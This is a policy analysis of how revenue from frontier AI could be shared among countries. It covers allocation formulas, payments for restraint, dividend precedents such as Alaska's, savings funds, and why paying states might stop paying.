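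The argument for allocating aid by performance ratings is that aid does more for growth where policies are good. Such ratings are harder to justify for a pool of AI revenue, because recipients are meant to be entitled to the money rather than receive it at the payers' discretion. If the payers controlled the institution that set the ratings, they could cut a country's share without breaking the agreement.

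High exponents on performance also make exceptions necessary. Countries at war tend to have bad ratings, so the formula gives less to some of the people who need it most. IDA now adds 75 percent to the allocations of some countries at risk of serious conflict and 100 percent to those of some countries emerging from a crisis. The number of countries receiving this kind of extra money rose from 7 in 2018 to 15 in 2025.

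*The Global Justice Report* (2026), from the Global Justice Project based at the World Inequality Lab, proposed a fund that would pay every country the same amount per head for climate investment, education and health. The money would come from taxes on roughly the richest 1 percent of the world's population, and later from the fund's own investments. The fund would spend an average of 10.3 percent of world output a year until 2060. At the current size of the world economy, that is about $12 trillion a year, more than a thousand times the size of the pool in the example.

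Equal payments per head are worth far more to poor countries relative to their income. According to the report, they would average about 9 percent of output in sub-Saharan Africa, 5 percent in South and South-East Asia, and 2 to 3 percent in Europe and North America. Because the money comes from very rich people, the fund can redistribute a great deal without favouring poor countries in its formula, and voters in rich countries also receive payments. Equal payments from an AI pool would redistribute less if ordinary customers bore the charge through higher prices.

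The Global Justice Fund would also require countries to meet demanding targets for emissions, deforestation, spending on schools and health care, and the distribution of income and wealth. A state that missed these targets might not receive the dividend it was otherwise entitled to.

The table applies each rule to the four states and ignores limits on eligibility. The IMF row uses only output, with the compression applied. The IDA and Asian Development Bank rows assume every state has the same performance rating. The Asian Development Bank's fund for poorer members uses an exponent of 0.6 for population and −0.25 for income.

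| Rule | Large poor state | Smaller poor state | Rich state | Very small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, output only | 13% | 1% | 86% | 0.4% |
| Global Justice Fund | 71% | 7% | 21% | 0.4% |
| IDA, without ratings | 77% | 8% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Asian Development Bank, without ratings | 67% | 17% | 15% | 2% |
| Population divided by income | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

### A pool in two parts

A pool can have two parts, each with its own formula, since no single formula in that table would both help the poor state and restrain the rich one. One part would be shared according to need, for example in proportion to each state's population divided by its income. The other would go only to states that had promised not to build frontier AI.

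The restraint part needs a measure of what each state gives up. Total economic output is a crude measure, but every country already publishes it, and it roughly reflects how much a state could spend on AI. Without the IMF's compression, the rich state has 87 percent of the four states' output. The table shows how the division of the pool changes as the restraint part grows, if all four states sign.

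| Restraint part | Large poor state | Smaller poor state | Rich state | Very small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.0 billion | $898 million | $108 million | $9 million |
| 10% | $8.2 billion | $820 million | $967 million | $11 million |
| 30% | $6.6 billion | $664 million | $2.7 billion | $15 million |
| 50% | $5.1 billion | $507 million | $4.4 billion | $19 million |

With a 30 percent restraint part, the rich state receives 25 times as much as before, and the two poor states lose about a quarter of their money. They would lose much more if the whole pool were divided by output. Yet $2.7 billion is less than 0.1 percent of the rich state's income, and the entire $10 billion is only 0.3 percent. If its government believes that frontier AI will transform its economy or security, a pool of this size cannot buy its restraint.

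Guaranteed access to the best models, or a promise of protection, may be a better inducement for rich countries than money, which could then go to poor countries. Dennis and colleagues compare such bargains to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology. Guaranteed access carries security risks, but it would probably persuade a country with 60 million well-paid people more than money would.

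If a scheme does pay for restraint in cash, it would be safer to keep those payments and the money for poor countries in separate accounts, with the size of each fixed in the treaty. Otherwise, each time a capable state demanded more, the payers could take the money from poor countries that had no way to object.

Separate accounts also allow different penalties, and IDA has some experience with partial ones. From 2020 it held back 10 or 20 percent of a country's allocation if the government missed agreed steps on managing its debt, and returned the money if the government caught up within the next year. It held back SDR 498 million in the 2023 fiscal year and returned SDR 486 million the next year, so the penalty seems to have worked, at least for the countries with the most money at stake. In 2025 IDA replaced the penalty with a 10 percent bonus for governments that complete the steps.

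A similar penalty would suit a late inspection report or a missing entry in a chip registry, but it would be too light for training a forbidden model. A state can copy and hide such a model within hours and cannot credibly undo the training. It would therefore have to lose its whole restraint payment for years, though it would keep any poverty payment it received.

### Threatening to develop AI

Any payment for restraint gives states a reason to look dangerous. Suppose the restraint part is $3 billion a year and is divided according to a direct measure of AI capability instead of output. Inspectors give the four states 100 points in total, of which the very small state has 2, so it receives $60 million a year. It then spends $50 million a year on a data centre and foreign engineers, and its score rises to 6. It now receives 6/104 of the money, or $173 million a year. The state has gained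 $113 million a year by spending $50 million, even if it never meant to train a frontier model.

The other three states together lose $113 million and have a reason to respond in the same way. The payers would then be funding the capability growth they wanted to prevent. Dennis and colleagues raise the related concern that, in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between states, so a state that had stayed out of the race decides it can win.

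One safeguard is to measure capability as it was before anyone proposed the payments, so that a state could gain nothing by building more. But the measurement would slowly go out of date, and a country that became a serious contender ten years later would receive too little to hold it back. The treaty could allow a new measurement every five years and limit how much any score can rise. This would leave some reward for threats, but the reward would be small and slow to arrive.

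Basing shares on economic output instead of capability largely removes the problem, because a government cannot easily enlarge its economy as a threat. But output is a less accurate basis for payment. A rich country with no interest in AI would receive as much as an equally rich one with three promising laboratories, so some of the money would buy nothing. Seeking more precision would be a mistake until inspectors have a measure of capability that states cannot inflate.

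### Floors and caps

Very small states receive little under almost every formula that includes population. IDA therefore pays each eligible country a base amount before it applies the formula. This amount has risen from SDR 1.1 million to SDR 15 million a year, or about $20 million, which is about $200 per person in a country of 100,000.

In the four-state example, a floor of $50 million per state would cost $200 million, and the formula would divide the remaining $9.8 billion. The very small state would receive $59 million instead of $9 million, and the large poor state would lose only about $130 million. With all of the roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries included, the same floor would take $6.5 billion of the $10 billion pool, and even IDA's $20 million would take more than a quarter. A floor of perhaps 0.05 percent of the pool per country, or $5 million here, would never take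 more than 7 percent of the pool.

Caps, by contrast, prevent one government from receiving most of the money, which payers may not want and other recipients may resent. But capping a state's share also limits what its people receive. If no state could have more than half of the example pool, the large poor state would get $5 billion, or $25 per person. The formula would then divide the other $5 billion among the remaining three states, and the smaller poor state would get $4.4 billion, or $221 per person. Because their country is smaller, its people would receive about nine times as much as people with the same income in the large poor state.

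Capping payments per head would be fairer, as would capping them as a share of a government's budget if the worry is that the government cannot spend the money well. The fund could hold any excess for that country until later years.

### Governments that adjust their figures

When money depends on a statistic, the people who compile it have a reason to adjust it. Development banks have seen this happen with project ratings. Several base a country's next allocation partly on the condition of its existing projects, so a troubled project can reduce the country's funding. According to the Global Environment Facility's Independent Evaluation Office, most such organisations have changed this measure or considered doing so, partly to remove the incentive to under-report projects at risk.

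A state can gain a lot by reporting false figures. If the smaller poor state overstated its population by 10 percent, the formula that divides population by income would pay it another $81 million a year. If it understated its income by 10 percent, it would gain about $90 million. Nearly all of either gain would come from the large poor state, which would have good reason to question the figures. With 130 recipients, each would lose so little that probably no government would question them.

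A smaller exponent reduces the temptation to understate income. With IDA's exponent of 0.125, understating income by 10 percent would raise a country's weight by only 1.3 percent. But the formula would then hardly respond to real poverty either. It is better to keep the larger exponent and limit recipients' control over the figures, for instance by using United Nations population estimates and averaging income over three years. With averaging, however, a country whose economy collapses this year would have to wait for most of the extra money until the bad years had entered the average.

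## Paying governments or people, at once or from a fund

Once a formula has set a country's share, the pool can pay the money to the country's treasury or directly to its people. It can also pay out each year's receipts as they arrive, or save them in a fund and pay out part of the fund each year.

### Treasuries or individuals

When the pool is small, governments can make better use of the money than individuals can. A $10 billion pool divided among the 700 million people in low-income countries comes to about $14 each per year. If each transfer costs $1, monthly payments would use up $12 of that. The government of a country of 20 million people could instead spend its $280 million share on roads or vaccination campaigns, which no individual can buy with $14. At $100 or more per person, transfer costs matter much less, and a family of five could buy livestock or repair a roof.

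Governments also sign the treaties, and one that has promised not to develop frontier AI will expect the payment for that promise to reach its own budget. It may regard direct payments to its citizens as foreign interference and refuse to let an outside body register recipients. If it does allow the payments, it can recover the money, for example by cutting food subsidies by $50 per person when the pool starts paying each person $50.

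The risk of corruption is the main argument for paying individuals rather than governments. A minister can divert a single transfer of $280 million, but stealing 20 million small ones takes many accomplices, and people who know what they are due will notice if it does not arrive. But direct payments attract other kinds of fraud, such as invented names on the register and local agents who demand a cut.

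Reaching everyone is also difficult. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and more than a billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account. Paying by phone helps. In 2020 Togo sent emergency cash this way to hundreds of thousands of people it identified from its voter roll. But a foreign body would have needed the government's permission to use that roll, so even direct payments usually depend on the government's cooperation.

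A government that relies on transfers has less reason to answer to its taxpayers. Political scientists have long debated whether oil revenue has this effect, and the evidence is mixed. The risk probably grows with the size of the transfer. For a government that now spends $160 per person, an extra $100 would make up nearly two-fifths of its new budget. The pool could instead pay people directly and let their government tax some of the money back, so that ministers would have to ask taxpayers for it. However, taxing very poor people who work informally costs a lot relative to what it raises.

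### The 2026 survey

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, which the project ran with the Windfall Trust. Respondents wanted public services for their communities but cash from a global AI fund.

| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What should your community get if AI automates many jobs? | Free public services, 57% | Direct cash came last, 10% |
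| How should a global AI fund deliver its resources? | Cash straight to people, 67% | Government grants or better public services, 9% |
| Who should benefit when the budget is limited? | Fewer people in genuine need, with more for each, 55% | |
| Which regions should come first? | The poorest, even if AI did not cause their poverty, 64% | |
| Where should the fund launch? | Where need is greatest, even if distribution is slower, 65% | |
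| Who should govern a new fund? | A small expert team, 52% | |
| Who should govern it at global scale? | A large representative council, 69% | |
| How should the council's members be chosen? | For expertise, 48% | By election, 34%; by governments, 11% |
| Why should AI wealth be shared? | AI is built on shared human knowledge, 46% | To compensate for lost jobs, 32%; for use of personal data, 13% |

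The project suggests that people may want public services but not trust public institutions to deliver them. Asked whether they trusted their government to do what is right, 56 percent of respondents expressed distrust and only 27 percent expressed any trust. Their most common worries about an AI fund were corruption (48.7 percent) and government interference (32.2 percent). By contrast, 70 percent trusted public research institutions. Respondents also trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

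Distrust may not be the whole explanation, because the two questions were about different things. Someone can want her own government to run free clinics and still want a global fund, which has no clinics, to send money. The public services result also held across every income group and region, so the 67 percent does not show a general preference for cash. When respondents chose between two imagined societies, 52 percent preferred guaranteed jobs and 39 percent preferred a guaranteed income.

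The project calls the survey a structured dialogue rather than a representative poll. It recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, and 67 percent of them were under 35. They were also disproportionately urban, and all had reliable internet access. With an average of about 16 people per country, the survey provides little evidence about any one country, and it largely leaves out the very poor people whom most respondents wanted to help first.

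### A global dividend and its precedents

Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, describes the Windfall Trust's idea for a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals from a fund that holds wealth created by AI. The payment would begin as an income floor for the poorest communities, then rise and cover more people as the fund grew. Starting with the poorest would make the dividend much cheaper to launch, since paying $100 a year to all 8 billion people would cost $800 billion, more than eleven times as much as paying it only in low-income countries.

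Yelizarova wants each person to have a formal, durable claim on the money, and concedes that this will take creative legal work. As a warning, she cites Russia, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers. She concludes that people must understand and trust a scheme before the wealth arrives. Making the claim impossible to sell would be a simpler protection.

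She offers two precedents, Alaska's oil dividend and the casino payments of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina.

Alaska began saving part of its oil revenue in a fund in 1976 and has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. A formula in state law originally set the amount without a vote by the legislature. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, the governor vetoed almost half of the dividend. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). According to the Alaska Department of Law, the court held that the legislature's use of the fund's income is subject to normal appropriation and veto. Alaskans therefore receive a dividend only if the legislature votes for one each year.

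Those politicians now set the amount themselves because they widely consider the old formula unaffordable (Fortune, 2025). The payment fell from $1,702 in 2024 to $1,000 in 2025, when lawmakers were also cutting services because they expected much less oil revenue (Alaska Public Media, 2025). In 2026, nearly 600,000 residents were due $1,000 each plus $200 for energy costs (The Cordova Times, *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1*, 2026). The extra $200 came from higher oil prices during the war between the United States and Iran (KSTK, 2026).

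The old formula would have paid more than $3,650, according to the Juneau Independent. The fund could have afforded it. It had just returned 12.42 percent and grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). But the fund's payment to the state makes up about two-thirds of Alaska's unrestricted revenue, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and police. A fund can protect a dividend from a fall in oil prices, but a government that needs the money can still cut the dividend.

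The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays half of its casino revenue directly to members in two payments a year and keeps its investment funds separate, according to the tribe's code (*Revenue allocation percentages*, 2016). Yelizarova, by contrast, says the payments come from a sovereign wealth fund.

Members therefore feel a bad year almost immediately. The casinos closed for eight weeks in the spring of 2020 and then reopened at reduced capacity. The December payment fell by about a third, from $7,214 to $4,899 before tax (Kays, 2020, *Pandemic hit to per cap payments smaller than feared*). By June 2021 the payment had recovered to $6,583, which was $274 more than in June 2019 (Smoky Mountain News, 2021).

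The tribal government, which receives the other half, lost the same proportion of its casino income. In Alaska, politicians short of money could cut the dividend to protect the rest of the budget. The Cherokee code gives members a fixed share of casino income, so the tribal council would have had to change the law to do the same.

A majority of the council can amend the code. But under federal rules (Bureau of Indian Affairs, 2010), changes to the tribe's plan for dividing casino revenue need federal approval, and the tribe must provide a court or other forum for disputes over payments. The rules do not require a tribe to make such payments at all (Bureau of Indian Affairs, 2014). A global dividend could adopt the fixed share, the outside approval and the forum for disputes, but it would also need a treaty that obliged the pool to keep paying.

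### Spending the money or saving it

Oil states save because their oil will run out. The tax lawyer Leahey would follow their example by putting the proceeds of an American AI tax into a sovereign wealth fund. He cites Alaska and Norway. Norway's fund, worth nearly $1.8 trillion when he wrote, pays no dividend to individuals. The government uses it to support the national budget and aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, roughly the return it expects after inflation.

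AI revenue may grow for decades, so depletion is a weaker reason to save it than the risk that the revenue could fall suddenly or that the payers could stop paying. But saving a dollar means that a very poor person does not receive it today, when she may need it more than her children will.

Suppose a pool receives $20 billion a year, except in the second year, when AI revenue halves. The pool could spend everything it receives each year. It could instead put all receipts into a fund, already worth $400 billion, that pays out 5 percent of its value at the start of each year. Or it could pay out $18 billion and save $2 billion in each normal year, with a reserve that has reached $10 billion by the end of the first year. These figures ignore investment returns.

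| Year | Received | Payment if it spends everything | Payment at 5% of the fund | Payment with a small reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $18 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $18 billion |
| 3 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $19.5 billion | $18 billion |

Without savings, a government that had hired nurses with the money would have to dismiss half of them in the second year. Under the 5 percent rule, the payment falls by only 2.5 percent and does so a year later, which gives the government time to plan.

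The large fund takes a long time to build. If the pool started with nothing and saved all its receipts under the same rule, it would pay out only about $40 billion in its first ten years, instead of $200 billion. A 5 percent investment return would roughly cover the payouts, but the fund would still need about 20 years to reach $400 billion. The small reserve takes five years to build and reduces payments by a tenth, but it gives little protection against a lasting slump. If receipts stayed at $10 billion, the reserve would be nearly empty after one year, and the payment would drop to $12 billion in the next. The large fund would still be paying about $16 billion ten years after the fall.

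A pool can also begin by spending and gradually move to saving. Bannister (2023), in *Climate Justice Without Borders*, proposes a global charge on fossil fuels with a monthly dividend for everyone. She says that paying the dividend from a fund's income, rather than from the charge itself, would let it continue indefinitely. By her own figures, though, nearly all of the first year's dividend would have to come from the charge, because the fund would hold only $0.2 trillion and the $31 monthly payments would cost about $3 trillion. By 2050, more than half of the year's receipts would go into the fund. Spending first and saving later would also suit an AI pool whose first recipients are very poor.

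### A fund that holds AI shares

The fund might also hold shares in AI companies, which it could buy or collect as a tax. Altman proposed in 2021 that large companies contribute shares to a fund for American citizens, as Yelizarova notes. Such shares would gain value if AI took over much of the world's work, which is also when people who had lost their jobs would most need a dividend.

But a pool financed by a charge on AI already depends on the industry, and holding AI shares would make it more dependent. In the example, suppose the whole $400 billion fund is in AI shares, and their price halves in the second year along with AI revenue. That year's payment leaves $380 billion in the fund, which falls to $190 billion. New receipts of $10 billion bring it to $200 billion, so the third year's payment is $10 billion. The saving rule has only delayed the cut by a year, and payments will stay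 low until the shares recover. If AI shares were only a tenth of the fund, the third year's payment would be more than $18.5 billion.

Payments would fall less sharply if they were based on the fund's average value over several years, which is how Alaska limits what its legislature may draw. With a five-year average, the fund made up entirely of AI shares would pay $18 billion in the third year. But if the shares did not recover, the payment would keep falling each year.

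The safer course is to sell most of the AI shares gradually and buy other assets. The Cherokee code limits any single stock or company to 15 percent of the tribe's investment funds unless the council approves more. *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), a review from the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, found that governments' own funds remained highly diversified across industries despite the AI boom. However, recipients would miss part of the gain from any shares sold if AI companies became far more valuable.

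Holding the shares would also give recipient states a financial interest in faster AI development, because safety limits that reduced the companies' profits would reduce the states' payments. A levy on AI sales already creates some of this conflict of interest, and a large shareholding would make it worse.

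## Getting frontier states to agree and to keep paying

Recipients get nothing unless a frontier state decides it is better off paying than refusing. They also need to believe that the state will keep paying once AI has made it much richer and more powerful.

### When paying is worthwhile

A frontier state has a reason to pay if the benefits it would lose by not paying are worth more than the transfer costs. These benefits may include other states' restraint, access to their markets, their help as allies, or a more stable world.

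Suppose a scheme requires the United States to pay $10 billion a year. The government values other states' promises not to build frontier AI at $6 billion, access to their markets at $4 billion, and their help in enforcing export controls at $2 billion. These benefits total $12 billion, so the government pays. But if those states would have let American companies sell to them anyway, paying brings only $8 billion in benefits, so the government refuses.

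Other states' restraint is worth more to a payer that thinks AI is dangerous. President Trump has dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A government that believes this would pay little for other states' safety promises, though it might still pay to have fewer competitors.

Each frontier state would also prefer that the other pay. Suppose every dollar in the pool gives the United States and China 75 cents of benefit each, because both gain when other states stay out of the race. The table shows the net result for each country.

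| | China pays $10 billion | China pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pays $10 billion** | Both gain $5 billion | United States loses $2.5 billion, China gains $7.5 billion |
| **United States pays nothing** | United States gains $7.5 billion, China loses $2.5 billion | Neither gains |

Each of the two frontier states does better by not paying, whatever the other does, although both would rather pay together than have no pool. A treaty could solve this by making each state's payment conditional on the other's. The pool would publish its receipts so that neither government could hide a missed payment. But if one state refused to pay, the recipients would lose both contributions.

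### The case that sharing serves American interests

Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, argues that the United States could use shared benefits to compensate other states for adopting safety rules and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It could also use them to protect its lead, which would give American developers time to slow down for safety work without a rival overtaking them. For example, it might offer Taiwan money and more protection in return for a secure supply of chips and tighter export controls. Justen suggests that payments could be a fixed sum or a percentage of the profits of an index of AI companies. The second option would resemble a revenue share.

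Both frontier states already accept some of this logic. Dennis and colleagues cite an American partnership that pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries, and a Chinese initiative whose three principles include "shared benefits". They also explain that payments could discourage a race, because a state that trusts the offer may gain more from its share than from an expensive attempt to win.

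Justen cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent. This American aid program helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, strengthened American alliances and created customers for American goods. However, it lasted less than four years, and Congress voted the money annually. The plan is good evidence that the United States will pay generously for a strategic benefit, but weak evidence that it would do so for decades.

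Justen doubts that money alone would persuade a rival such as China to give up its most advanced AI development. The United States might also have to share power, for example by giving China some control over how the best American models are used. Justen adds that very large payments start to resemble shared power if the payer cannot take them back. Making a revenue share harder to revoke would therefore make it more reliable for recipients but also a bigger concession for the payer.

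Wiaterek and Snoeij object that sharing on these terms would reinforce American dominance. They expect it to work like foreign aid used to compete for influence, with poorer countries having to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. The money might arrive sooner, but Washington and Beijing would decide who received it and on what conditions. They point out that in global health, countries that supplied genetic material for research have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products.

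They propose instead that countries outside the frontier use their bargaining power. India is OpenAI's second-largest market and, by their account, the largest open market for big technology companies. It could demand a share of revenue, or access to advanced models, in return for letting developers sell there. This is more promising than an appeal to fairness because developers that refused could lose access to the Indian market. The approach would help Malawi less, since it has few customers to offer, unless India also bargained on behalf of other countries.

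Poorer countries are asking for more. According to Dunya News, 128 delegations raised AI at the UN in 2026, up from five in 2022. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries must not become mere users of technology that others design. So far, no frontier state has agreed to pay in response to these speeches.

### The aid record

In 1970 the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid. Only five of 31 OECD donors exceeded it in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. In 2025 total aid was little more than a third of the target amount. The United States, which never accepted the target, gave about 0.1 percent of its national income.

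Britain went further than most countries by writing the target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid into law in 2015. It met the target for several years, cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021, and then announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027. The law barely restrained the government because a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament. A law on sharing AI revenue with the same weakness would probably fail to protect payments in the first serious budget crisis.

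Aid is still an imperfect comparison, because donors often expect little in return, while a frontier state would get something for its money. But if the payments are mainly meant to reduce poverty, the aid record is probably the best guide to how long they would last.

### Digital services taxes

Other countries can also try to collect without the frontier state's consent, as some already do with digital services taxes. On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax on American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. The threat came a day after the European Union ratified a trade deal with the United States, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*. Trump wrote that the tariff "will supersede Trade Deals made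 with the Country, whether implemented, signed, or not".

Trump may have lacked the legal power to act that quickly. In February the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he imposed under an emergency-powers law, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under a law that allows such tariffs for only 150 days.

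Section 301 of the Trade Act, which covers unfair foreign trade practices, is slower but has no such time limit. In July the administration announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. In November the US trade office (USTR, 2026) proposed action under Section 301 against 14 economies over manufacturing. The US could use the same procedure to impose tariffs in response to an AI royalty.

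Turkey and Canada gave way to American pressure, but France, Italy, Austria and Britain still had digital taxes in July 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026). American threats also helped win American companies their exemption from parts of the global minimum tax. The United States had apparently not imposed the 100 percent tariff on any country by early December.

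Poland shows how the threat can slow a government that wants the money. On 31 July, its digital ministry published a draft 3 percent tax on large technology companies' revenue, which it expected to raise about 31.7 billion zloty over ten years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku. Budżet ma zyskać na nim miliardy* (2026). That is less than $1 billion a year, or less than a tenth of the value of Poland's annual exports to the United States.

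By August the Polish government was weighing the tax against its relations with Washington and might shelve the bill, according to Telepolis' *Google i Facebook nadal będą drwić z Polski?*. In late November the prime minister, Donald Tusk, said he favoured an EU-level tax, according to Money.pl's *Tusk chce podatku dla cyfrowych gigantów. Wskazuje na jedną przeszkodę* (2026). An EU tax would spread the risk of retaliation across 27 countries.

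### The shipping levy

The closest recent attempt at a compulsory global charge on an industry is the Net-Zero Framework of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping. Ships that exceeded emissions limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries, among others, move to cleaner shipping. IMO members approved a draft by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025. In October, after the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone adoption for a year.

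The next attempt ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia still opposed compulsory carbon pricing, and that the United States had proposed a voluntary reward scheme. IMO secretary-general Arsenio Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work harder. *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (World Resources Institute, 2026) reports that most countries backed the core design, including the fund, but a handful blocked progress.

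Several opposing delegations also argued that the treaty annex under negotiation does not cover compulsory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). An AI scheme added to an existing treaty could meet the same legal objection, so a new treaty might be safer even if it took longer.

Delegates did agree on an outline for a new, weaker text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it drops the two-tier emissions limits for now without specifying new ones. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, possibly with a return on their money. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Tonga warned that the outline merely postponed the main disputes until the next session,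 in April.

The investment option would be especially damaging in an AI scheme. A developer that owed $500 million could build and own a data centre in Nairobi, charge Kenyans to use it, and count the cost as its payment. Kenya might gain from the data centre, but its government would receive no revenue share. Small and poor states would probably get nothing, since developers would choose the most profitable sites.

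### Domestic politics

Even a US president who wanted to share AI revenue with other countries would need Congress to agree. Three recent US plans for raising money from AI include no payments to other countries, as Faivre and Cen describe them. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage, with contributions from technology firms. OpenAI has revived Altman's idea of an American Equity Fund.

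Voters in frontier states have their own claims on the money. Faivre and Cen report that an Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. An Ohio senator would find it hard to explain why a tax on those data centres should pay for clinics in Malawi.

Taxing AI is procedurally easier than promising to share the revenue. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass a tax bill by simple majority through budget reconciliation. A treaty to share the revenue would need approval from two-thirds of the senators voting, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. A permanent appropriation in an ordinary law would avoid the treaty vote, but a later Congress could repeal it.

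The Senate's treatment of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a discouraging precedent. President Clinton submitted the treaty in 1994, and the Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, which was enough to defeat it. One of the opponents' main complaints was the duty to share revenue from the outer continental shelf.

China's leaders do not face this kind of vote, so they could agree more quickly. They could also stop paying more quickly, because no independent Chinese court could make them pay.

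The public may be less hostile to global redistribution than these votes suggest. For *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries and found substantial support for a global tax on the very rich to help poor countries. They also surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain about a worldwide carbon price that would fund a basic income of about $30 a month for every adult.

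The researchers told European and American respondents that the typical person in their country would lose money under the plan. Three-quarters of the Europeans and more than half of the Americans still supported it. To test whether people were exaggerating their support to look generous, they ran a list experiment, in which respondents say how many policies on a list they support without saying which ones. They found no sign of exaggeration.

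These results are encouraging, but the plan would also pay people in rich countries, and respondents had not heard a campaign against it. The results also concern climate policy, and people may see a charge on AI differently. Telling people how rich they are relative to the rest of the world may not increase support. *Your Place in the World* (Fehr, Mollerstrom and Perez-Truglia, 2022) found that Germans underestimated their rank in the world income distribution, but correcting them did not change their support for global redistribution.

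### Why the temptation to stop grows

A royalty costs the payer more each year as AI earnings grow, while recipients may have less to offer in return. If the leading state's models pull far ahead, that state gains little from other states' promises not to compete, because they could not catch up anyway.

Suppose a frontier state's AI revenue is $200 billion in the first year and grows by 50 percent a year, and the state owes a 5 percent royalty on it. If the state stops paying, it permanently loses other states' cooperation, which is worth $30 billion in the first year and $3 billion less each year after that. The table compares the royalty with a fixed payment, in billions of dollars and without interest.

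| Year | Value of cooperation | 5% royalty | Payer's net result | Fixed payment | Payer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10.0 | +20.0 | 20 | +10 |
| 2 | 27 | 15.0 | +12.0 | 20 | +7 |
| 3 | 24 | 22.5 | +1.5 | 20 | +4 |
| 4 | 21 | 33.8 | −12.8 | 20 | +1 |
| 5 | 18 | 50.6 | −32.6 | 20 | −2 |
| 6 | 15 | 75.9 | −60.9 | 20 | −5 |

The payer benefits from paying the royalty for the first three years. In the fourth, it would save $33.8 billion by not paying and lose cooperation worth $21 billion, and the gap widens after that. If it stops paying after the third year, the recipients will have received $47.5 billion of the $208 billion they were due over six years.

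A heavy penalty for leaving would not make this agreement work. To keep the payer in for all six years, the penalty would have to exceed $106 billion, the payer's total losses in the last three years. But a payer that expected the penalty to keep it in would not sign, because it would be paying $208 billion for cooperation worth $135 billion.

The fixed payment costs $120 billion over six years, so the payer gains $15 billion overall. It would still be tempted to leave after the fourth year, but a penalty of just over $7 billion would stop it. The recipients would miss the royalty's later growth, but they would never have received most of that anyway, and they would get more than twice as much as from a royalty that ended after three years. They should be suspicious of a payer that insists on the royalty, because it could make $33.5 billion by paying for three years and then leaving.

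The value of cooperation might also rise. As training gets cheaper, more states could build something dangerous, so their restraint would be worth more. If that value grew by 50 percent a year, as fast as the royalty, the payer in the example would never gain by stopping. An agreement could allow for both possibilities by starting with a fixed payment and reviewing it every few years, though a stronger payer would have the advantage at each review.

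Justen describes a more extreme version of the problem. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break almost any promise with few consequences, because it would no longer need other countries' trade or fear their weapons. If other governments expected this, even wrongly, they might refuse an agreement today that would benefit everyone.

A frontier state also has to offer other states more to stay out of the AI race if they doubt it will pay. Suppose a state could spend $15 billion on a one-in-ten chance of winning a race worth $200 billion. The attempt would gain it $5 billion on average, so a certain payment of $6 billion should persuade it to stay out. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance of being paid, the offer has to exceed $10 billion. A frontier state that could bind itself to pay could therefore secure an agreement for less money.

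### Devices that could bind a payer

The most reliable arrangements give recipients money or assets before the paying state can back out. The others require someone to punish a very powerful state for not paying.

With advance payment, the payer transfers each year's money in January, the recipient limits its AI development for that year, and inspectors report in December. If the next payment doesn't arrive, the recipient has still been paid for the year it limited development. But it may already have lost its engineers and sold its chips, so the first payment should also cover the cost of rebuilding. The payer could borrow the money it needs before most of the AI revenue arrives. A large advance puts the payer at risk, because the recipient could keep the money and secretly resume development.

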